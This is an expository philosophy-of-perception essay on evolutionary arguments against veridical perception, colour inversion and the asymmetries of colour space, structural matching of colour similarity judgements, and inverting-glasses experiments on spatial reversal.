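Something that looks A is most probably the second food, and something that looks B is most probably the third. A Truth animal therefore compares the benefits of those two foods, 4 and 3, and takes A. But the average benefit of things that look A is 5, and that of things that look B is 6.6, because things that look B are more often the rare and very nutritious first food. A Fitness-only animal takes B and does better.

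According to the theorem, if we consider all possible fitness functions and all possible distributions of states, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

(*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of percepts. This comes to one third for four percepts, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for a hundred and one. The result covers infinite populations and sufficiently large finite ones.

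The bound comes from counting how often the two strategies would favour the same percept, the only case in which Fitness-only might not win outright. Prakash and colleagues treat the two choices as unrelated, which they justify by allowing fitness to vary almost arbitrarily from one state to another. In nature, similar amounts of food or salt usually bring similar benefits, so the fitness of the most probable state predicts the average fairly well, and the strategies will agree more often. If each percept could have only one cause, they would always agree, however many percepts there were.

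A more basic difficulty is that both strategies use the same percepts. The theorem compares two ways of choosing, and the Fitness-only animal relies on just as much information about the world as the Truth animal. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 30 per cent chance of rain does not have a less accurate view of the weather than someone who leaves it at home because it will probably stay dry. Prakash and colleagues reply that comparing the strategies required a common framework, and that the result counts against the whole idea of perception as inference to states of the objective world. However, it counts only against acting on the most probable state and ignoring the other possible states.

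### Perception that serves several goals

In Hoffman's models an animal has one goal at a time, but real animals use the same senses for many purposes. Gary Lupyan, in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, points out that a five-foot plastic hamburger and a ten-foot one are equally useless as food, but says it would be a mistake to conclude that they should look alike. He accuses Hoffman's group of confusing perception with decision-making.

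In Berke and colleagues' example, the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. Suppose a pool's feeding value falls evenly from 100 points with no salt to 0 at a salt level of 100. If the frog lays eggs and feeds equally often, and always knows which it is doing, its average payoffs are as follows.

| How its two percepts divide the pools | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
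|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 and above 50 | 50 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Middling (25 to 75) and extreme | 62.5 | 50 | 56.3 |
| Below 33 and above 33 | 55.6 | 61.1 | 58.3 |

Dividing pools into middling and extreme is useless for feeding. With two percepts, the compromise with the highest average puts a single boundary either a third or two thirds of the way up the scale. Adding a second goal has made it best to keep the order of the quantities.

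Berke and colleagues tested this idea in simulations. Each of 1,000 animals started with a random assignment of red or green to each of eleven quantities of a resource. In every generation, the animals made 100 choices among randomly selected quantities. Before each choice, the program drew a payoff function from a fixed set, and the animals picked the colour with the higher expected payoff under that function. Their preferences could therefore change with the payoff function while their colour assignments stayed fixed. Animals with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which copied their parent's colour assignment with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues classed an assignment as veridical if one colour covered all the smaller quantities and the other covered all the larger ones.

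They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine sets of payoff functions. With a single function, a veridical assignment was the most common at the end of only 8 per cent of the simulations, much as Hoffman's group would predict. That share rose to 12 per cent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

This result depends on perception staying fixed when goals change. A frog that saw pools as middling or extreme when laying eggs, and as low or high when hungry, would get 62.5 points at both tasks. Berke and colleagues think perception does not shift with goals in this way. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But they acknowledge that this view is controversial and present their argument as conditional on it.

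In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs Hoffman's model as a signalling system. A sender, such as the visual system, observes a quantity and sends one of four signals to a receiver, such as the motor system, which chooses among three resources. When a middling quantity is most useful, the best order-preserving strategy scores 0.479 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best strategy of any kind scores 0.675. Much of this gap comes from a rule that the receiver must always choose the highest-ranked signal, even if it covers the largest and least useful quantities. If the receiver could prefer a middle signal, just three order-preserving signals, with boundaries at 0.35 and 0.65, would score 0.62.

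Martínez's main objection is that in Hoffman's model a single cue contains everything the animal needs to know about what is useful. Usually animals must combine information from several senses and from memory. He describes a model, inspired by bark beetles, in which each of two responses is best in a different context and the sender does not know which context it is in. Since the sender cannot work out what will be useful, the best it can do is report the quantity and leave the decision to the receiver. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, similarly find that partly accurate perception does better in changing environments.

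More recently, Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint, has offered a mathematical account that covers both sides' results. An animal uses one fixed set of percepts to estimate what things are worth for many tasks. If two states, with probabilities *p* and *q*, are the only ones that produce a certain percept, then failing to distinguish them adds

*pq* / (*p* + *q*) × *d*

to its average squared error, where *d* is the squared difference between their values, averaged over the tasks. For a frog that only lays eggs, pools at 20 and 80 are both worth 40 points, so *d* is 0 and nothing is lost if they look alike. For a frog that also feeds half the time, the same pools are worth 80 and 20 as feeding places, so *d* is 1,800. If it has enough percepts, the best arrangement will separate them. Dalla Riva concludes that selection favours preserving just the distinctions that an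 animal's tasks require. How much of the world's structure this includes depends on the animal's way of life, and so the simulations alone cannot tell us how much our own perception preserves.

### Order and accuracy

A perception is veridical if the world meets its accuracy condition. Both sides in this debate instead treat percepts as veridical if they preserve the order of the quantities that cause them, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. A frog that sees every pool as 10 units saltier than it is preserves the order but is always wrong. A frog that divides pools into middling and extreme does not preserve the order, but its percept of a middling pool is always right if it presents the pool as having between 25 and 75 units of salt and occurs only when the pool does. Likewise, the nervous mouse's alarms are mostly false if they mean that a cat is coming, but all true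 if they mean that something is coming.

Hoffman's group would therefore have to show what percepts represent before they could show that selection favours *misperception*. Cohen (2015) argues in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* that their case rests on "significant misapprehensions", and Berke and colleagues count him among the critics of how Hoffman's group characterises veridicality. In a rejoinder to Cohen, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman denies that percepts are veridical representations of either fitness or objective features of the world. The simulations alone cannot support this denial, because they test whether selection favours percepts that vary in a certain way with the amount of food or salt. An animal's percepts could vary in that way whether they represented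 the amount, its usefulness or something else. Some philosophers hold that a state's history of selection determines its content, but the simulations do not test that theory.

In the models, it also makes no difference which percept goes with which quantity. Mark and colleagues say that their red and green are arbitrary labels, and that nonsense syllables would do as well. In Berke and colleagues' simulations with 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of the final animals divided the quantities as evenly as possible, and assignments with red for small quantities were as common as those with green. If we think of the labels as colour experiences, selection favoured neither Invert nor Nonvert.

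Inheritance may still make relatives alike. A lineage would have to change all eleven assignments to swap the colours of an even division, and many of the intermediate steps would do worse. This gives us some reason to expect that members of a species share one set of labels, and so that few people are like Invert, but it doesn't give us reason to think the shared labels are accurate.

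## Sorting, matching and similarity judgements as tests for colour inversion

Choosing a blue card over a yellow one requires only that the two cards look different, so it cannot distinguish Invert from Nonvert. An experimenter can instead ask a subject to pick the odd one out of three cards, arrange chips so that neighbours look alike, or rate how similar two colours are. Her responses to these tasks depend on the relations among her colour experiences, which a swap may disturb.

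Suppose Nonvert compares a tomato, a lemon and a lettuce. The tomato and the lettuce look least alike to her, because red and green are opposite hues. Now suppose another woman is like Nonvert except that she has Nonvert's yellow experience when she sees red things and Nonvert's red experience when she sees yellow things. To her, the lemon and the lettuce look least alike. Asking her once which two look least alike would reveal the difference, without her having to describe her experiences.

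An inversion can escape such tests only if it is a *structure-preserving mapping*, which reassigns the experiences but leaves every relation among them unchanged. Let *d*(*a*, *b*) be how different experiences *a* and *b* are, and let *s*(*a*) be the experience that Invert has where Nonvert has *a*. If both women compare their experiences in the same way, they will agree about every pair of colours only if

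*d*(*s*(*a*), *s*(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*)

for all *a* and *b*. A second fault, in how Invert compares her experiences, could hide any swap whatever, just as the compensating arm hid the shifted vision. Without such a fault, and if all Invert's experiences come from the same range as Nonvert's, *s* has to map that range onto itself. Colour space must then have a symmetry, as a square does, which looks the same after a quarter turn.

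### Four hues on a circle

A simple colour space might contain only red, yellow, green and blue, equally spaced on a circle in that order. Each hue then has two neighbours and one opposite. Of the 24 ways to reassign the four hues, eight preserve all the distances between them. Red can go to any of the four positions, but green must then go to the opposite one. Yellow can go to either of the two remaining positions, and blue takes the last, which makes 4 × 2 = 8 mappings.

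| Mapping | How red, yellow, green and blue things look, in that order | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | red, yellow, green, blue | nothing |
| Quarter turn | yellow, green, blue, red | lightness |
| Half turn | green, blue, red, yellow | lightness |
| Three-quarter turn | blue, red, yellow, green | lightness |
| Red and green trade places | green, yellow, red, blue | unequal spacing |
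| Yellow and blue trade places | red, blue, green, yellow | lightness |
| Red trades with yellow, green with blue | yellow, red, blue, green | lightness |
| Red trades with blue, yellow with green | blue, green, yellow, red | lightness |

Invert's swap is the half turn of the hue circle. If the four hues differed only in their positions on the circle, no similarity judgement would reveal this swap or any of the circle's other seven symmetries.

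Suppose that yellow is the lightest hue and blue the darkest. An experimenter can ask a subject to match each coloured card to a grey of the same lightness. Nonvert matches the yellow card to a pale grey. Someone with a half turn has Nonvert's blue experience when she looks at that card, so she matches it to a dark grey. Only two mappings keep yellow lightest and blue darkest: the one that changes nothing and the one that swaps red and green.

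If red is also closer to yellow than green is, we can detect the red–green swap by asking whether the tomato or the lettuce is more like the lemon. Nonvert says the tomato, while the subject with the swap says the lettuce. This rules out the last mapping other than the one that changes nothing.

Each asymmetry in colour space therefore gives an observer a test on which Invert and Nonvert differ in how likely they are to give a particular answer. The number of such tests depends on the shape of human colour space.

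### The asymmetries of human colour space

The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued in the 1980s that human colour space is much less regular than it is in stories about inversion. Saturated yellow is far lighter than saturated blue. Darkened orange turns into brown, which looks like a different colour, while darkened blue still looks blue. Pale red is pink, but pale green is still green. There also seem to be more distinguishable shades between red and blue than between yellow and green. Invert's swap exchanges these two stretches of the colour circle, but their shades cannot be paired one to one if one stretch has more than the other.

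People also describe red as warm and green as cool. In *What Was Molyneux's Question a Question About?*, Cohen and Matthen link this to the twelfth-century philosopher ibn Tufail, who imagined a man who gains his sight and finds that colours match the descriptions he had been given. Cohen and Matthen remark that Hardin's discussion could be taken to imply that such a man, if told that red is dark and warm and green is bright and cool, might identify the two colours by these descriptions. If he could, a person with red and green experiences swapped would describe the two colours differently from the rest of us.

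But warmth is weaker evidence than lightness, because we may have learned to associate red with fire. If so, Invert would have learned to associate heat with the way fire looks to her, and she would call that look warm too. The test works only if red experiences seem warm without learning.

Stephen Palmer, a psychologist, carried out a symmetry analysis of colour space in 1999, taking lightness and saturation into account as well as hue. He concluded that simply reversing the rainbow, so that red things look violet and violet things look red, would disturb the relations among colours. Three other transformations might not disturb them:

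- red trades places with green;
- yellow trades places with blue, and white with black;
- all three pairs trade places.

Yellow and blue can trade places only if white and black do too. Yellow is normally close to white in lightness, and blue is closer to black. If a yellow card looks dark blue to a subject and pale greys also look dark to her, she will still match the card to a pale grey. The lightness test in the four-hue example assumed that her experiences of grey were like Nonvert's.

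Palmer thought that even these three might fail, depending on how much weight we give to categories such as brown and pink. To a subject whose red and green are swapped, brown, which is dark orange, will look dark yellowish green. Nonvert treats brown as a colour in its own right but dark yellowish green as a kind of green. If this reflects a difference between the experiences of those two colours, the subject with the swap will group brown things in an unusual way. If it is only a naming habit, she will have learned the same habit as everyone else, and her grouping will not reveal the swap.

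Relations beyond colour may restrict inversions further. In a reply to Palmer, Van Gulick (1999) argues in *Out of sight but not out of mind* that the nature of colour experience also depends on relations to things outside colour space. Dazzling light, for instance, makes people squint and look away, but it would look dark to someone whose experiences of white and black were swapped. The swap would show in her behaviour if discomfort depends on how bright things look. If discomfort depends only on the light's intensity, she would squint when others do, at things that look dark to her.

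Similarity judgements about colours seem to depend at least partly on the visual system, and not only on the light that reaches the eye. Similar colours often come from similar mixtures of wavelengths, but flickering black and white bars can also make people see colours. *Isomorphisms and subjective colors* (Lockhead and Huettel, 1999) reports that the relations people perceive among these colours resemble those they perceive among pigments. Lockhead and Huettel take this as evidence that people with similar physiology have experiences with the same structure.

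Palmer drew from his analysis a general limit on behavioural evidence, the *isomorphism constraint*. Behaviour can show at most that two people's experiences have the same structure, and it cannot reveal differences that leave that structure intact. He also imagined a "colour machine" that was meant to match the structure of human colour experience without having any experiences. Viger (1999), in *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences*, replies that a system with that structure would have to be far more complex than the example suggests. A machine that needed only to order colour chips could work in countless ways. If it also had to reproduce brown, dazzle and the other features of human colour experience, it might have to work much as we do, and it would then be less obvious that it lacked our experiences.

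### An argument that undetectable inversion is impossible

The asymmetries count against particular swaps in human beings. Some philosophers have made the stronger claim that undetectable inversion is impossible for anyone who speaks a language with colour words. In *On the Coherence of Inversion*, Littlejohn sets out one such argument, which he finds in John Gibbons and Pär Sundström. It concerns twins, Ingrid and Norma, who grew up together and apply the same colour words in every situation they will ever face. The inversion hypothesis is that red things seem to Ingrid the way green things seem to Norma.

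1. Shown a red tile, both sisters sincerely say that it is red. Both know what the word means, so both believe that the tile is red.
2. They then hear that the lighting may have been deceptive. Both say that they no longer know whether the tile was red, but that it seemed red.
3. An inversion would not stop Ingrid from knowing how things seem to her. So both sisters know that the tile seemed red.
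4. Nobody can know what isn't true. So the tile did seem red to both of them.
5. So the tile seemed the same colour to both, and the inversion hypothesis is false.

A defender of inversion might reply that the tile seems red to both sisters but that what it is like to see it differs between them. The argument rules this out with two assumptions. The first is that an experience that represents a tile as red disposes its subject to believe that the tile is red. Both sisters believe this, so both experiences are supposed to represent the tile as red. The second is intentionalism, from which it follows that the two experiences have the same phenomenal character.

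Littlejohn replies that the same reasoning would prove that colour blindness doesn't exist. Amy and Belinda are also twins, but Belinda cannot tell red from green by sight. Their parents make sure that neither ever sees anything red. Both learn the word "green" from green things and apply it correctly. When shown a green tile, both say and know that it is green. When they hear about the deceptive lighting, both say that it seemed green. If each knows how things seem to her, the tile seemed green to both, and so it seemed the same colour to both. Yet Belinda is colour-blind and Amy isn't, so the argument must contain a mistake.

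The argument requires only that the sisters mean the same by their words and know how things seem to them. Belinda can meet both conditions in her controlled surroundings. The argument does not depend on the fact that Ingrid and Norma would use colour words alike in any situation they could meet, while a single tomato would reveal the difference between Amy and Belinda. Someone who denies that Belinda means green by "green" will have similar grounds for doubting that Ingrid means red by "red", and will then have to give up the argument at step 1.

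Littlejohn distinguishes two senses of "seems". In the *doxastic* sense, how a tile seems to someone is what she would believe about it if she took her experience at face value. In the *phenomenal* sense, how it seems is a matter of what her experience is like and, for an intentionalist, what it represents. When Belinda says that the tile seems green, she is right in the doxastic sense, because she has learned to recognise green things by sight. It doesn't follow that her experience is like Amy's. The argument about Ingrid shows at most that the red tile seems red to her in the doxastic sense, whereas the inversion hypothesis concerns the phenomenal sense.

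People often recognise properties that their experience does not represent. Littlejohn gives the example of someone who hears an engine and knows at once that it is the neighbour's Harley. If the sound came from another make that sounded the same, the listener would have heard it correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about its source, so we wouldn't call his mistake an auditory illusion. Ingrid might likewise recognise red things through an experience that does not present them as red.

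Littlejohn keeps the remaining assumption, that experiences dispose people to form matching beliefs, by suggesting that one disposition can override another. A fridge magnet is disposed to fall because of its weight, but its magnetism holds it up. Similarly, Ingrid's experience of a red tile might dispose her to believe that the tile is green, while her training in using colour words leads her to believe that it is red.

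The magnet comparison is of limited help. We can tell that the magnet is disposed to fall by holding it away from the fridge and watching it fall, but if Ingrid's inversion is undetectable, no similar test could reveal her hidden disposition. A child who had not yet learned any colour words would have nothing to override the disposition, but she also couldn't express a belief that something is green. This problem doesn't undermine the objection about colour blindness, which shows that the original argument fails even if Littlejohn's account of Ingrid is wrong.

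He accepts that, if Ingrid and Norma differ in the way he describes, one of them has colour experiences that are not veridical. The argument against intentionalism that he criticises gives no reason to deny this, since it starts only from what the twins say and believe.

Harrison reaches the same conclusion as Gibbons and Sundström by a different argument. In *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint* (1999), he argues that there could not be two sets of experiences that differ in quality but have all the same relations, because nobody can coherently specify two such sets. The obvious way to specify an inversion is to say that red things look to Ingrid the way green things look to Norma. Whether this specifies anything depends on whether it makes sense to compare two people's experiences when no behaviour could bear on the comparison. Verificationists deny that it does.

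### Inversions that the asymmetries do not exclude

Intentionalism is a claim about every possible subject, so a defender of the inversion argument does not need human examples. Shoemaker pointed out that even if our own colour space is too irregular to invert, other creatures could have one that is regular enough. For example, a species might see hues on a perfect circle, all equally light and equally saturated, so that it sees no brown or pink. Two members of this species could experience opposite hues on the circle whenever they looked at the same thing, and still agree in every similarity judgement.

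If such creatures are possible, they provide the pair that the argument against intentionalism needs. But their possibility gives us no reason to doubt that other humans have experiences like our own. Someone who accepts that they are possible can still think that the irregularity of human colour space rules out hidden inversions among us.

Invert might also have experiences outside the human range. A pianist can play a melody in another key, changing every note but keeping the intervals between them. Similarly, Invert's colour experiences might all be unfamiliar to us but stand in the same relations as ours, with one lighter than the rest and another turning into something like brown when darkened. The mapping *s* would then take Nonvert's colour space to a different space with the same structure. No asymmetry could rule out this mapping, because the new space would have the same asymmetries.

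Harrison's objection is harder to answer here. We can describe an ordinary inversion by saying that tomatoes look to one person the way lettuces look to another. With unfamiliar experiences, we have no such comparison and can say only that they differ from ours. But our inability to describe an experience is weak evidence that nobody could have it, since people born colour-blind cannot say what red looks like even though other people see it.

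Another reply, which Block makes in *Wittgenstein and Qualia* (2007), is that the argument for qualia works even if others could detect the inversion. The argument against intentionalism requires only that neither subject misperceives. We might detect Invert's inversion by asking her to count the shades between red and blue, but her odd answers would not show that she misperceives tomatoes. The asymmetries therefore matter much more to whether we could discover an inversion than to whether intentionalism is true.

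### Pseudonormal vision

A possible human case comes from the genetics of colour blindness. The retina contains three types of colour-sensitive cell, or cone, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. The visual system distinguishes red from green mainly by comparing the signals of the long-wave and medium-wave cones. A ripe tomato stimulates the long-wave cones more, relative to the medium-wave cones, than a lettuce does.

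Each type of cone's sensitivity depends on its pigment. On the genetic model that the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin discussed in 1996, red–green colour blindness arises in two main ways: either the cones that normally contain the long-wave pigment contain the medium-wave pigment, or the reverse. Either way, both types of cone respond identically, so comparing their responses no longer distinguishes red from green.

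Suppose a man inherits both changes. Each type of cone then contains the pigment normally found in the other. The two types respond differently again, so he can distinguish red from green and pass the usual tests for colour blindness. But if the connections behind his cones are like everyone else's, a tomato produces in him the signal that a lettuce produces in other people. Nida-Rümelin calls this vision *pseudonormal* and suggests the man may see red things as others see green ones.

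She cites an estimate that 14 men in 10,000 have pseudonormal vision. If the two changes are independent, one can make such estimates by multiplying their frequencies. Changes that occurred in, say, 2 per cent and 7 per cent of men would occur together in 0.14 per cent, or 14 in 10,000. Men are more likely to be affected because the genes for both pigments are on the X chromosome, of which they usually have only one.

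The estimate is a prediction from a genetic model, and it is disputed whether these men's experiences would be inverted. One reason for doubt is that long-wave and medium-wave cones appear to differ in very little besides their pigment. If the pigment determines a cone's type, then changing the pigment changes the type, and a man with both changes has ordinary cones in different places.

The case for inversion depends on the cones' connections being fixed before birth, regardless of which pigment each cone contains. The connections might instead develop in response to the signals that the cones send. The visual system of a pseudonormal man would then sort his cones by how they respond to light, and his later processing would be like anyone else's.

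Philosophers who think that an experience's character depends on its functional role have another reason to deny that the men are inverted. Red things cause a state in a pseudonormal man that leads him to say "red", stop at red lights and group tomatoes with strawberries. On their view, this state is therefore the same kind of experience that other people have when they see red things. Nida-Rümelin objects that a philosophical theory should not rule out in advance a hypothesis that follows from serious science. This is reasonable, but the science she relies on concerns pigments and cones. A conclusion about experience also requires an assumption about which stage of visual processing determines what an experience is like, and the genetics does not provide one.

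Studying pseudonormal men would also test the asymmetries. Their supposed inversion is the red–green swap, the first of the three that Palmer thought might go unnoticed. If red is closer to yellow than green is, and the spacing depends on the stages after the cones, men with inverted experiences should make unusual similarity judgements. If pseudonormal men made ordinary judgements, either their experiences are not inverted or human colour space is symmetrical in the relevant way.

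### Matching two colour spaces without labels

Researchers who compare two people's similarity judgements usually pair the colours first, then check whether, for example, both people give the red and orange cards the same similarity rating. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) set out to compare the structure of people's similarity judgements without assuming which colours correspond.

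They recruited participants online and kept data from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision. The second group described themselves as colour-blind and took an online version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for numbers hidden among coloured dots. Most of them probably had a red–green deficiency. In each trial, a participant saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated how different they were on an eight-point scale. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour paired with itself.

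No participant rated more than 162 different pairs, which is far too few to reconstruct a space of 93 colours. Kawakita and colleagues therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time, taking 75 ratings from each. From each pool of 9,600 ratings, they estimated a position for every colour in a 20-dimensional space, so that the distances between positions matched the ratings as closely as possible. They could then compare the spaces of two groups.

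The comparison ignores the names of the colours and uses only the distances within each space. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between colours *i* and *j* for one group, and *D′*(*k*, *l*) the distance between *k* and *l* for the other. If we match *i* with *k* and *j* with *l*, the mismatch is

(*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D′*(*k*, *l*))².

In a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, a computer searches for the matching with the smallest total mismatch over all pairs. It may match a colour partly with one colour and partly with another, and each mismatch is then weighted by the strength of the two matches involved. The search can get stuck at a matching that is better than similar matchings but not the best overall, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the best result. They checked how many colours the search had matched with themselves only after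 choosing that result.

They repeated the whole procedure for 20 random pairs of groups of each kind. The following table shows how often, on average, the correct colour was among the best matches.

| Groups compared | Correct colour ranked first | Among the top three | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
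| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Neighbouring shades among the 93 colours are very similar, so many of the first-place errors are presumably small. Matching between the typical and atypical groups failed almost completely, probably because reddish and greenish colours look similar to people with a red–green deficiency.

A conventional comparison would have made the two populations look more alike. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.66 for one pair of typical and atypical groups, 0.88 for two typical groups and 0.91 for two atypical groups, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In simulations, Kawakita and colleagues found that structures with a correlation of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance. The result also depends on the stimuli. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* describes a similar comparison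 between people's visual judgements of materials and their verbal descriptions, in which the two structures agreed on broad categories of material but individual items did not match one to one.

In all 20 comparisons between typical groups, the search matched far more colours correctly than expected by chance. If human colour space were as symmetrical as the four-hue circle, several matchings would have equally little mismatch, and the search would often have settled on one that matched reds to greens. The results therefore suggest that one matching fits the structure of typical colour judgements better than any other, as we would expect from Hardin's asymmetries.

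Part of the effect may come from the choice of the 93 colours, because an uneven selection from a symmetrical space would itself be asymmetrical. The participants' ratings may also have reflected what they knew about colour words, and not just how the colours looked, as Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who thinks of brown and orange as different colours may rate them as less similar for that reason. Testing people who know less about colour words can reduce this influence. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025) presents a task in which young children can rate pairs of colours at four levels of similarity without describing them.

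### What a match of structure leaves open

Suppose that Invert took part in the study, and that her inversion preserved every relation among her experiences. She would give every pair of circles, such as red and orange, the same rating as Nonvert. The computer would match her red circle with Nonvert's red circle, because it matches circles by the ratings they receive. A perfect match therefore does not favour shared experiences over an inversion that preserves these relations.

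Kawakita and colleagues treat a match between two people's colour similarities as necessary but not sufficient for them to have the same experiences. Kawakita's earlier workshop version, *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, stated more emphatically that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's, though only "from a structural perspective". That qualification is essential because the same method also matches human colour similarities with those of some language models. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) report this result in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* without concluding that the models have colour experiences.

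In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to inferring shared colours from shared structure. A person who sees red differently from you, he argues, may see every other colour differently too, while the structure of her experience remains the same as yours. A transposed melody likewise keeps its structure though every note changes. The objection's force depends on whether the differences stay within the range of human colour experience. Within that range, the asymmetries among colours leave few inversions that would preserve the structure, and perhaps none, so a detailed match is substantial evidence against an inversion. The asymmetries don't rule out experiences outside that range.

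Pooling also hides differences between individuals. The 128 people in a group contribute to a single structure, which one unusual person would barely change. If the estimate for pseudonormal vision is right, we should expect fewer than one person with it among the 426 typical participants, even if all had been men. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would require more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

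Similarity judgements can also bear on content by counting against particular assignments of colours to experiences. If a subject's experience presented yellow things as blue and blue things as yellow, but presented greys correctly, she would match a yellow card in lightness to a dark grey, and we could detect her error. But we can infer an experience's content from the assignment that remains only if we assume that the experience presents things as having one of the familiar colours. If a subject's experiences had the right structure but were unlike any of ours, her judgements would not show whether those experiences presented a tomato as red or as having some property for which we have no word.

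## Inverting glasses, mirror worlds and the perception of space

Human colour space is irregular, so there are few ways to swap colours without anyone noticing. Space is much more regular with respect to left and right. A mirror image keeps every distance and angle in a scene, so reversing left and right is a structure-preserving mapping. Someone with reversed experience would still agree with us about which things look close together and which shapes look alike.

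A spatial reversal is also hard to hide because we act in space. Suppose we reverse only a woman's vision, so that a cup on her right looks to be on her left. She will reach to the left and miss, unless her arm compensates by going right whenever she tries to move it left. Even then, she would see her hand move left while feeling it move right. To remove that conflict, we would have to reverse her feeling of her own limbs, and then her hearing, touch and sense of balance, whereas a colour swap requires no such changes to the other senses.

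Lee's *The Experience of Left and Right* describes what a complete reversal would be like. When a man with reversed experience turns clockwise on the spot, he has the experience you have when you turn anticlockwise. When a ball hits his left elbow, he feels what you feel when one hits your right elbow. Bells on his left sound to him as bells on your right sound to you, and a bitter crystal dissolving on one side of his tongue seems to be on the other.

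### Experiments with inverting glasses

Inverting glasses change vision but not the other senses or the muscles, so they create a conflict that a complete reversal would avoid. Experimenters have used them since the 1890s to find out whether people can learn to act normally again, and whether things then look normal too.

*The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017), a history of this research, begins with George Stratton, a psychologist at the University of California who experimented on himself. He looked with one eye through a short tube of lenses that swapped up with down and left with right. He wore the tube for 87 hours over seven days and covered his eyes at night. At first he missed the things he reached for and had trouble walking. Chairs seemed to hang in the air and taps seemed to drip upwards. By the end there were moments when things looked upright.

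Stratton's own account, *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image*, is more guarded. When he put the lenses on for the seventh day, his experience at first seemed the same as on the sixth. He felt more at home in the scene only when he paced rapidly up and down the room. He also found that sight and touch agreed better during quick, practised movements than when he sat and looked.

The experiments at Innsbruck began with the question of whether we must see things as in front of us. In 1931 the psychologists Theodor Erismann and Hubert Rohracher presented results from a mirror device that exchanged front and back. Two years later, Erismann wore prism glasses for three weeks. The glasses distorted the scene without inverting it, so that walls and sheets of paper slanted and everything shifted when he moved. He wrote on the first day that his relation to the world was "constant and secure",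 even though the images kept changing.

Erismann's student Ivo Kohler continued this work, and some of the Innsbruck experiments lasted months. People who wore mirrors that turned the scene upside down learned to move about competently, and after about a week some reported that things looked upright again. But in Japanese experiments of similar length, the wearers' awareness that their vision was reversed remained stronger than their sense that the new scene was real.

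In 1999 a group at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt published an attempt to reproduce the return of upright vision. The subjects were four men in their twenties, three of them members of the team. One wore prisms that rotated the scene 180 degrees, as Stratton's lenses had, for ten days. The other three each wore a mirror that swapped only up and down, for seven, eight and ten days.

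By the third day all four could walk without a stick. In the second half of the experiment they found their way through a crowded department store and rode a bicycle. Finer skills recovered less well. On the last day the men still took about twice as long as before to copy a model in building bricks, and they always read ordinary print more slowly than upside-down print, which the glasses turned the right way up.

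None of them said that upright vision had returned, even when they touched what they were looking at. At times they felt that they were upside down and the world was upright, though they knew this was false.

The Frankfurt group also gave the men a test that did not require them to describe how the world looked as a whole. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, because our visual system treats light as coming from above. The same disc looks like a hollow when it is turned upside down. All but one of the men kept giving the answers expected of someone who saw the discs inverted. From the fifth day, three quarters of the other man's answers fitted the discs' real orientation. Brain scans showed no reversal in how the early visual areas map the visual field.

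This test is weaker evidence about how things look than it may seem. The visual system probably works out shape at an early stage, from the direction of shading on the retina. A later stage might change how things look without affecting the men's answers. Their reports are therefore the main evidence that the scene still looked upside down to them.

Glasses that reverse only left and right produced a more complicated result. In *Through the inverting glass*, Degenaar (2014) describes wearing such glasses himself. At first, things seemed to lie in one direction when he moved his head and in another when he moved only his eyes. He needed 123 hours of practice to see where things were without this conflict. The change was abrupt, like an ambiguous drawing switching from one figure to another, but his experience remained different from normal vision.

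Degenaar thinks the question of whether the scene stays inverted or turns upright again depends on a misleading picture of vision as an inner image, which must be one way up or the other. If he is right, wearers may have meant different things by "upright". One wearer might mean that he no longer makes mistakes and now feels at home, as Stratton did while pacing. Another might mean that things look just as they did before he put the glasses on, which the Frankfurt men denied.

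### Recovered behaviour and reported appearance

Someone watching the Frankfurt men cycle past would have had little reason to think that the street looked upside down to them, but what they said and how slowly they read did suggest it. These experiments show that skilled movement can recover while other behaviour still reveals a difference. They are not examples of an undetectable inversion, because speaking and reading are also behaviour.

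The men could report the difference because they remembered how things had looked before and had learned the words "up" and "down" without the glasses. Someone who had worn such glasses since birth would have no earlier experience for comparison and would have learned to call the sky "up" however it looked to her. Experiments in which adults wear the glasses for a few days or weeks cannot show whether things would look inverted to her. We also cannot assume that she would cope. When experimenters rotated the eyes of cats and kittens, neither learned to compensate, and within days the animals largely ignored what they saw.

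Even a child who adapted to inverting glasses might have to adjust her movements to her vision. In a complete reversal, nothing would need adjusting, because the senses and muscles would already match from the start. Philosophers therefore use imagined cases to find out whether such a reversal is possible.

### Lee's inversion hypothesis

According to Lee's *inversion hypothesis*, there could be someone who classifies things, tells them apart and gets around exactly as you do, but whose experiences are normally left–right reversed compared with your experiences of the same things.

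Lee imagines an apartment and its exact mirror image to argue that such experiences could stay coherent as the person moved about, which some people doubt. As the inverted man walks through the real apartment, he has the experiences you would have on the matching path through the mirror apartment. Every position in one apartment corresponds to a position in the other, so his experiences fit together as well as yours would.

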